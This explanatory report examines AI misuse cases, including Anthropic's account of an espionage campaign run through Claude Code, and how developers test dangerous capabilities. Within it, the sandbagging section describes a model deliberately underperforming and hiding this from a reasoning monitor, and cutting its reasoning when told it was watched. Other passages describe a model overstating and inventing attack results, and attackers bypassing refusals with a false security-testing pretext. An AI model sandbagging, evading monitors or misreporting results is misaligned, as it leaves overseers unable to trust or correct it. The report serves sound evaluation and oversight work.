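The most disputed misuse case so far is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public two months later. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

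The attackers built a framework, a piece of software that divided an attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. The attack then went roughly as follows:

1. A person chose a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them.
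3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other systems. A person had to authorise the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into the network.
5. Claude searched the stolen data for anything of intelligence value, and a person decided what to keep.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. It inferred this from the timing and volume of requests, which reached several per second, and from the large amount of data going into Claude relative to the text coming out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

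The speed is good evidence that software was issuing the commands, since nobody can type that fast, but it is weaker evidence for any particular percentage. The estimate covers only the tactical work, not the effort of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part and "human intensive" in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have required a team of about ten without AI, but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

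Counting requests also credits the AI with work that achieved nothing. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. An agent that tries a hundred useless passwords would increase the AI's share of the activity without bringing the attackers closer to their goal.

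Press coverage lost some of the nuance. CyberScoop's article was otherwise careful about the human role, but it opened by describing a breach of at least 30 organisations. That was the number of targets, and Anthropic had not confirmed most of them as victims.

Security researchers quickly objected to Anthropic's report. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) challenged the 90% figure, and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some critics called the report "made up". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He added that the attackers had used ordinary tools that could already be detected, so the report gave defenders nothing to act on. Anthropic itself had said that the attackers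 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done just as well, and how often people had to step in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. His reply answers the charge that defenders got nothing, at least for those with such an agreement, but it doesn't help outside researchers check the story.

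Anthropic has since published more about the campaign. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but found that it used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. They concluded that it stood out because of how the attackers had connected the techniques, which let Claude go from one stage to the next by itself. They also described the set-up, which ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. This partly answers Easterly's questions, but they still gave no indicators.

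The September 2026 report doesn't provide indicators for the 2025 campaign either. Anthropic refers to that campaign only as the source of a method that many other attackers have adopted. The report does provide indicators for many of its new cases, including the dating apps. Anthropic therefore seems to have accepted that the public should get some technical evidence, though it hasn't supplied any for the campaign that prompted the complaint.

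Indicators would not have settled the argument about autonomy. A list of addresses could help a victim find the intruders, or help another security company connect them to a known group, but it can't show whether a person or a model decided what to do next. To check the 80 to 90% figure, an outsider would need the logs, or at least a sample and an explanation of how Anthropic counted.

Outside evidence makes some of the newer cases easier to believe. Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a group with apparent ties to Russian espionage. In another case, Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform, and linked it to a company called S2T. The platform closely matched a leaked S2T brochure that Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, had written about in 2023. These sources don't confirm everything Claude did in either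 case.

### When the company has a stake

A developer that publishes misuse cases wants to appear vigilant and has reasons to present its models as powerful and its safeguards as effective. These interests distort a report in different directions, so a reader can't correct for them by assuming that every threat is a bit smaller than the developer claims.

The conflict of interest is greatest when a company reports on criticism of its own industry, as OpenAI did in June 2026 with the Chinese campaign against American data centres. The posts had almost no audience, and OpenAI could have chosen many other cases. Publishing this one could lead readers to associate any complaint about data centres and electricity bills with Chinese propaganda. A complaint can be true even if a foreign government secretly promotes it, and evidence about who wrote the posts doesn't show how data centres affect electricity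 prices. Anthropic's September report has no comparable case about critics of AI companies.

It does have a long section on companies that compete with Anthropic. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of illicit distillation, the covert copying of Claude's abilities. The largest campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic is the alleged victim, the investigator, and a commercial rival of the accused. It says it has high confidence in the attributions, but outsiders can't check how it connected thousands of fake accounts to particular companies.

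Some support comes from three US agencies, which in the same week accused Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort to copy American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). The Next Web reports that their advisory named six companies and that the Chinese government rejected the claims. The agencies are a useful second source because they don't sell AI models. But the American government has its own rivalry with China, and the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies.

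Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem because the copied model gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. One way to assess it is to ask which harms would matter to someone with no stake in the company's profits. For example, Moonshot's customers, whose passwords allegedly went to Claude without their knowledge, have a grievance whether or not Anthropic lost money.

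Other passages in the report are good advertising. According to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and the best model from an unnamed American competitor. Zhipu's staff allegedly thought both had weaker safeguards. The story may well be accurate, but it is also what Anthropic would like customers and regulators to hear about its newest product.

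I find the unflattering details easier to trust, since a company has little reason to invent them.

Claude wrote much of the code that the chikungunya platform used to send refused requests to other models. The developers had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox virus, evade the immune system. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the application.

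### Faster attacks or new abilities

People who study AI and hacking often disagree about whether AI gives attackers new abilities or just helps them do what they already do faster. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues found no evidence that OpenAI's models had given hackers "novel offensive capabilities". A month later, Anthropic described its espionage case as a fundamental change. Both could be right about their own cases, because the models were used differently. In one of OpenAI's malware cases, its models wrote pieces of code that a Russian-speaking developer probably assembled and ran elsewhere, whereas in the espionage case Claude Code ran commands against the targets itself.

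The best evidence for the view that AI makes attackers faster but doesn't give them new methods comes from Verizon's analysis of the banned Claude accounts. Verizon counted how many known malware examples already used each technique the attackers had asked about. The median technique had 55, according to Munera. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. TechTarget likewise took the figures to mean that attackers mostly use AI to automate and scale up well-known methods.

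This measure is bad at detecting novelty, however. ATT&CK sorts attacks into broad types, so breaking in through a previously unknown flaw can fall under the same heading as breaking in through a well-known one. It also has no category for an AI agent that runs a whole attack. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 of their observations to existing categories, but warned that ATT&CK leaves out the behaviour that distinguishes the most dangerous attackers.

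Anthropic's September report contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique. But the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The exploit created an administrator account without a password and worked on at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. Exploiting software flaws is an old method, but a new flaw is still serious for the victim because no patch exists yet.

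AI can also give a person an ability that is new to them, even if others already had it, rather than only speeding up work they could already do. The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria spoke no Arabic. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes people with few technical skills who used AI to develop ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock victims' files and demand payment.

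Some of the people in these cases already had relevant skills. One of the undergraduates had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The people in Anthropic's weapons cases already had hardware expertise and used Claude mainly for the software. Stories about amateurs gaining state-level capabilities can therefore exaggerate how much of the skill came from the model.

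AI can also speed up work enough to make a new kind of attack practical. The hacktivist worked alone, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist also built a search engine that combined stolen records with tens of millions of rows of leaked data, so that anyone could look up people connected to a political movement by name. An expert team could have done all this without AI, but one person probably could not have done it in a few months. Anthropic argues that when attacks take less effort, it becomes worthwhile to target victims who would not have justified it before.

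By late 2026, a few well-documented cases had shown that AI can give attackers new abilities as well as speed. This holds even if Anthropic chose those cases for being exceptional, but they can't establish how often attackers gain new abilities. The broader sample of banned accounts suggests that most attackers still use Claude for familiar techniques. Both sources include only the attackers Anthropic caught, so they may leave out the most skilled ones.

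## How a model's risks are assessed without its safeguards

To estimate what skilled attackers could do with a model if its safeguards failed, a developer tests the model itself, usually before release. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose a way that someone could misuse the model.
2. Obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse.
3. Bring out its best performance.
4. Score it against human experts or earlier models.
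5. Compare the results with a capability threshold.
6. Choose safeguards to match.
7. Estimate the risk that remains.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful example because the system card gives detailed results for most of these steps.

### From a threat to a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, beyond the help that tools offered in 2021. A novice is anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field.

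No developer can directly test whether a model would help novices make weapons, since that would mean asking them to try. OpenAI instead looks for the stages where a novice would probably get stuck. It says one of the main obstacles is likely to be laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how people learn on the job and rarely write down. In its tests for the High threshold, OpenAI therefore asks the model what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. If novices get stuck elsewhere, such as in obtaining materials, the scores will be a poor measure of the danger.

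### Helpful-only models

A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if it could answer every question correctly. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for a version with a "negligible rate" of safety refusals on these tests. Developers usually use a *helpful-only model*, a version trained or altered so that it does not refuse.

Developers can switch off classifiers and other safeguards outside the model before testing it. Refusal is harder to separate because it is part of the model. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge but leaves it awkward to use. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may teach refusal at the same time. The same round of training can reward a good answer to a chemistry student and a refusal to a poisoner,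 so there may never be a version that is fully capable but has not yet learned to refuse. An early version might refuse less, but it would also be less capable, so testing it could underestimate the danger.

In that case, the developer has to make a helpful-only model, for example by repeating the later training without the refusals, or by training the finished model to comply. This substitute may differ from the released model in other ways. Bowen and colleagues say that it should be at least as capable as the released model on uncontroversial subjects, where neither version refuses. A developer can check this by giving both versions the same harmless tasks.

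A model's helpful-only version sometimes scores lower than the model itself. On an OpenAI test that involves predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. On another test, about which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 to 0.42. OpenAI reported both results for each test and used the higher one in its summary of the protein test. That is the right choice for a worst-case estimate, since an attacker would also prefer whichever version worked better.

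Developers can also use helpful-only models to assess the kinds of misuse described in misuse reports. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an influence operation by itself and found it well below the ability required. The fully trained model refused, so testing that model alone wouldn't have shown whether it was capable of running one.

### Elicitation

*Elicitation* means using prompts, tools, computing time and further training to bring out the most a model can do, in order to match what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI says testers should use the model's most powerful settings and the best supporting software. If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), testers should also train the model further, because anyone who downloads it could do the same.

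The length of a test can determine whether a model succeeds. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser. They gave it the source code, standard research tools, internet access and up to 64 subagents, which are additional AI agents that share the work. The experts supervised the model for safety but could not offer it ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. They then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours.

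The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, its probability of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

A model that succeeds 30% of the time on one attempt will succeed at least once in four attempts about 76% of the time. The 76% figure is often the better guide to danger in hacking, because an attacker can see which attempt worked. It can be misleading in biology, where a novice with four different answers may not know which to trust.

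### Scores and thresholds

For biology tests, OpenAI generally sets an "indicative threshold" at the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of other experts. The table shows Astra's results on the four tests for the High threshold. The last column gives the results with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
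|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | The experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after the adjustment, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. This decision required judgement, because a model that beats virologists at troubleshooting questions may not enable a novice to make a weapon. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers the scores alongside other evidence, such as outside tests. It can recommend that the company treat the threshold as crossed or not crossed, or ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

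Tests for the Critical threshold have no such human comparison. In these tests, the model predicts the results of real experiments, most of them unpublished. OpenAI set the pass marks through internal discussion and advice from outside experts, and admits that this is difficult. In one test, which involves predicting how well altered versions of a virus will assemble, Astra scored 0.528, below the provisional pass mark of 0.600. It would have passed if OpenAI had set the mark at 0.500.

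Anthropic faced a similar problem with CB-2, its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons, and considered expert opinion in its decision. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models' system card, reports a consensus among the experts that the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some thought it had reached the level of a knowledgeable specialist, but none considered it a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded that the model still made too many mistakes that were hard to catch, but applied strong biological safeguards anyway.

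A company can also take precautions before it is sure what a model can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for deciding when to take precautions, but it makes companies' ratings harder to compare, because one company may give a model a high rating when in doubt while another waits for proof.

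### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each to safeguards, and assess how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. OpenAI describes three broad claims that could justify releasing a model despite the danger from malicious users: the model refuses reliably even when people try to trick it, monitoring stops misuse before it does too much harm, or the people with access can be trusted.

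OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most serious biology prompts, Astra's responses were safe 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3%.

Whether the remaining failures matter depends on the threat. OpenAI is less concerned about a single dangerous biology answer because it expects an attacker would need tailored help at many stages, and refusals, blocks and bans would make that help hard to get. This argument is weaker for hacking, where one working exploit may be enough to start an attack.

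The final estimate of residual risk is a judgement expressed in words rather than a number. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To give a number, OpenAI would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how many will get past the safeguards and how many of those will then cause serious harm, and nobody has good figures for all three.

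### How OpenAI's scoring rule changed

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI originally planned to rate a model's risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a combined category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each area would have one rating for the risk before mitigation and another for the risk that remained afterwards, both on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. Testers would run the same tests on versions of the model with and without safeguards. The versions without safeguards would include variants that OpenAI had trained for a particular kind of misuse, to approximate the "worst known case".

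The ratings had consequences:

- If the pre-mitigation rating was High or Critical, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft of the model.
- If the post-mitigation rating was above Medium, it could not release the model.
- If the post-mitigation rating was above High, it could not develop the model further, except to make it safer.

In OpenAI's invented example of a scorecard, persuasion was Medium before mitigation and Low afterwards.

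The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the post-mitigation rating. A Capabilities Report now covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report covers the protections. The High and Critical ratings refer only to ability, so adding safeguards does not lower them. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium ratings because they had played no practical part in its work. It also moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through usage rules and misuse investigations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the change, objects that the most extreme persuasive abilities in the 2023 version were too dangerous to leave to society to deal with. It also argues that a company needs to track risks long before they become problems.

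There is a good case for separating the reports, because rerunning a test with safeguards on can measure refusals but not bans, identity checks or investigations, which depend on who is using the model and for how long. A Safeguards Report can cover all of these. OpenAI also said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version had stronger requirements for sufficiently minimising a risk.

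The disadvantage is that outsiders lost a simple rule. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could have released Astra only if it rated the model's cyber risk Medium or lower with safeguards on. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to find the safeguards sufficient, and it decides what is sufficient.

The meaning of the ratings changed too. Under the 2023 version, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra met the newer definition but might not have met the older one.

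OpenAI was still using the two-threshold system when it released Astra. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework about its legal duties, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing severe risks. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also said there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. By then, OpenAI had already responded to the danger by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and tightening security.

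### Meta's Muse Spark, before and after

Meta's framework still gives a risk level for a model with its safeguards on. In its April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.

For the first rating, Meta tested two kinds of ability. One was scientific knowledge and skill that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a virology test, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 87.3% on questions about laboratory procedures, ten points higher than GPT-5.4. The other kind was closer to actual weapons work. Meta tested the model on the main obstacles to making and using a weapon, and compared it with three unnamed open models:

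| Obstacles | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out the plan | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Meta concluded that it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute materially to the disasters described in the company's framework. This is a weaker conclusion than finding that the model would do so. The table also shows that another available model, open model A, matched Muse Spark on one set of obstacles and beat it on another.

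The second rating depends mainly on refusals and monitoring. The deployed system refused 98.0% of requests on a biology benchmark and 99.4% on one about chemical agents, the highest rates among the models Meta compared from four companies. Meta also set up systems to detect people who keep trying to misuse the model and to monitor possible threat actors over longer periods.

Other results in the same report are less impressive than these refusal rates. In one of Meta's tests, an AI attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got Muse Spark to break the company's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test covered forbidden content in general and used the model alone rather than the complete Meta AI system, so the result doesn't contradict the 98% refusal rate. But it suggests that a high refusal rate on a benchmark may drop against a persistent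 attacker. Meta's case for "moderate or lower" risk therefore also depends on its monitoring working.

Meta also rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for cybersecurity, but in this case because the model was not very good at hacking. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in one benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%, and none of the longer attack scenarios in another. The cybersecurity rating therefore depended less on safeguards, and if they failed, only the chemical and biological risk would return to high.

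In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) said that the company could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk from the model without safeguards. With safeguards, the rating was again "moderate or lower", so the final ratings alone did not show the change.

### When refusals hide ability

In some tests presented as measuring a model without safeguards, the model still refuses some requests. Bowen and colleagues found this in Meta's earlier hacking tests of its Llama models, which Meta had described as "without guardrails". Readers therefore need to know how often the model refused.

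Testers can treat a refusal in several ways. If a test has *n* questions, and the model answers *c* correctly and refuses *r*, the score could be:

- *c / n*, if refusals count as wrong answers
- *c / (n − r)*, if the testers leave refusals out
- *(c + r) / n*, if refusals count as correct answers

Astra's results on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or cautious partial answers. Its score is 63% if those 16 count as wrong, 86% if they are excluded, and 90% if they count as correct. The threshold was 80%, so whether Astra passed depends on the scoring method.

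OpenAI uses the last method, which gives the highest score the model could have achieved if it had answered every question. SecureBio left refusals out when it tested Astra. This assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be wrong if those were the hardest or most dangerous ones. Scores adjusted for refusals in different ways may therefore not be comparable.

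Counting refusals as correct also distorts trends, because a model can appear more dangerous when it only refuses more often. Astra refused more of these questions than earlier models did, which raised some of its adjusted scores. OpenAI attributes most of the rise to safety training rather than greater ability.

Counting refusals as successes is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but 16 out of 60 is hard to describe as the "negligible" rate that OpenAI's framework calls for. The adjustment makes less sense for long research tasks, because it assumes that the model could have completed the whole project. OpenAI therefore also reports scores from a helpful-only model on its tests for the Critical threshold.

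### Tests that stop working

A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer shows differences between them. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. Astra may have relied partly on memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

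OpenAI responded by building a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results supported the conclusion that Astra was a very capable hacker, even though its earlier perfect score was unreliable.

Saturation is a bigger problem for the next threshold. OpenAI thinks two of the three biology tests Astra passed may be saturated, and is considering retiring them. They can still support a High rating, but are of little use for measuring how far above High a model is. The company needs harder tests for that, and these bring new problems. It has retired one test in which models designed DNA sequences, because another AI program marked the answers and a model could have raised its score by learning that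 program's mistakes.

A low score can also come from a badly designed test or weak elicitation. In another test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. Each task had exactly one right answer, so random guessing should have scored about 20%, unless the scoring corrected for guesses. Astra's zero probably reflects how it approached the task more than what it knows about proteins. The test software also leaked the fact that there was only one right answer, which some earlier versions of Astra discovered from a setting containing the words "single_true".

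### Safeguards built into training

Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous by changing what it learns. Anthropic, for example, tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. In 2023, OpenAI listed removing material from training data as a possible mitigation.

A helpful-only model still has a safeguard if its training included steps meant to weaken a dangerous capability. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, for example, would comply with requests for help with hacking, but it would still have gone through the training intended to make it worse at hacking. To measure the effect of that training, Anthropic would need a second model that hadn't gone through it, and training one could be very expensive.

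Whether the missing comparison matters depends on how thoroughly the training worked. If the model never learned a skill, a thief who stole the model wouldn't get that skill either, and a low score accurately reflects the danger. But if the training only suppressed the skill, an attacker might restore it with a little more training. Testers can check by training the model on hacking tasks themselves. If its scores recover quickly, the original result understated the danger.

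The meaning of "pre-mitigation" depends on what a company counts as a safeguard. One company might count changes to training as a safeguard and try to estimate the risk without them, while another might treat the same changes as part of the model and include them in its "pre-mitigation" assessment.

### Models that hold back effort

All these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. Deliberately doing worse on a test is called *sandbagging*. To measure Astra's ability to sandbag, OpenAI instructed it to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An equal drop in percentage points on the test about unpublished laboratory procedures would have taken Astra's unadjusted score from 48% to about 33%, below the threshold.

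OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning then caught less than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging if the model tried to hide it.

This experiment shows what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do, because Astra was following instructions. Another experiment gives some evidence of its tendencies. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning than it did without the warning, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks. But in the multiple-choice test, merely mentioning the monitor did not lead Astra to hide its sandbagging.

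Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. Meta then found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. Meta found too little evidence to conclude that the model was sandbagging of its own accord on the tests of dangerous abilities, but acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make sandbagged results look credible.

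Under OpenAI's framework, the company can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Assuming a limit is safer if the company can't tell whether the elicitation method has worked, but it may lead to strict safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

### Lower bounds and human uplift trials

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, even when the model does not deliberately underperform. If Astra fails to break into a browser during testing, someone with a better prompt, more time or a new tool might still succeed with it a month later. "Below Critical" therefore means that the testers did not find Critical abilities with the methods they used.

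However, a lower bound on a model's ability doesn't establish a lower bound on harm, because a person still has to understand the model's advice, obtain materials and do the work. A model can score higher than virologists on troubleshooting questions and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

Human uplift trials try to measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task, usually a harmless substitute for the dangerous one, but only one group can use the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. OpenAI sketched several such trials in 2023. In one, biology students would write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, all with a search engine and some also with GPT. In wet-lab trials, participants do practical laboratory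 work.

The results can be uncertain even when the trial is well designed. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29. That range includes both no benefit and a very large one. Finding no statistically significant uplift in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

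A trial's result also depends on its comparison group. OpenAI's High threshold is based on uplift over the tools available in 2021. If the people without the model can use today's search engines, which often include AI answers, the trial will probably underestimate that uplift.

The Future of Life Institute considers uplift trials and the quality of elicitation when it assesses companies. For Astra, OpenAI relied partly on earlier wet-lab studies and said that further studies might change its decision to treat the model as High. A trial could lower the estimated risk by showing that novices can't use the model's information, or raise it by showing that they need less expertise than testers assumed.

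## What is learned from results both with and without safeguards

If a model gives no help with a dangerous request when tested with its safeguards on, it may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but refuse. Testing it without safeguards shows whether it is able to help, but not whether the finished product would refuse. Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI argued in March 2025 that either result alone is misleading, and that decisions about who should have access to a model require both.

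### Four combinations of ability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether they would be dangerous without safeguards and whether they reliably refuse harmful requests with safeguards. The four combinations have different consequences for offering a model as a service, where the company keeps the weights on its own computers, and for publishing the weights for anyone to download.

| Ability without safeguards | Refusals | Access through a service | Publishing the weights |
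|---|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Strong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Not dangerous | Weak | Acceptable for now, but a more capable successor needs better safeguards | Acceptable for now |
| Dangerous | Strong | Acceptable if the company also protects the weights from theft | Unsafe |
| Dangerous | Weak | Unsafe until the safeguards improve | Unsafe |

The last column depends only on the model's ability, because people who download a model can also remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers this much easier than doing the same to a closed model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, includes one comparison in which the institute's experts needed about 20 minutes to find a way past the safeguards of an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one. A high refusal rate is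 therefore a poor reason to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Releasing a model's weights can therefore create risk even if the model itself is harmless. The four-way table leaves out this risk because it covers each model separately.

Claude Fable 5 is a recent example of a dangerous model with strong refusals. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. It still offered the model to the public as a service, with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. Anthropic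 at first gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Anthropic restricted Fable because of the danger it posed without safeguards, and could offer it widely only because it was confident in those safeguards. Requests that Fable doesn't answer fall back to Opus 4.8, so the risk also depends partly on that model.

Weak refusals are easy to overlook in a harmless model because nothing bad happens when they fail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that never tests such a model's safeguards won't know whether they would be good enough for a more advanced version. It could find out only after releasing a model capable of real damage.

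Google DeepMind's safety framework includes a similar comparison. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company may consider whether a model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks make its risk "substantially lower" than that of a dangerous model without safeguards. It may also consider what other public models can do and how often people have attempted the same kind of misuse, so misuse cases can inform its release decisions.

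### The 2025 demonstration

To show how the two results could be used together, Bowen and colleagues tested four now-outdated models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

As outsiders, the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' underlying ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. These questions test potentially dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough that a model with safeguards will usually answer them. To measure compliance, they turned WMDP-Chem questions into 39 open-ended requests of the kind someone might make while trying to build a chemical weapon.

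They then chose an acceptable level of accuracy. The last two columns show how the verdict on each model depends on that choice. Compliance above 20% counts as weak refusals.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Verdict with a 60% accuracy limit | Verdict with an 80% accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Dangerous, strong refusals | Not dangerous, strong refusals |
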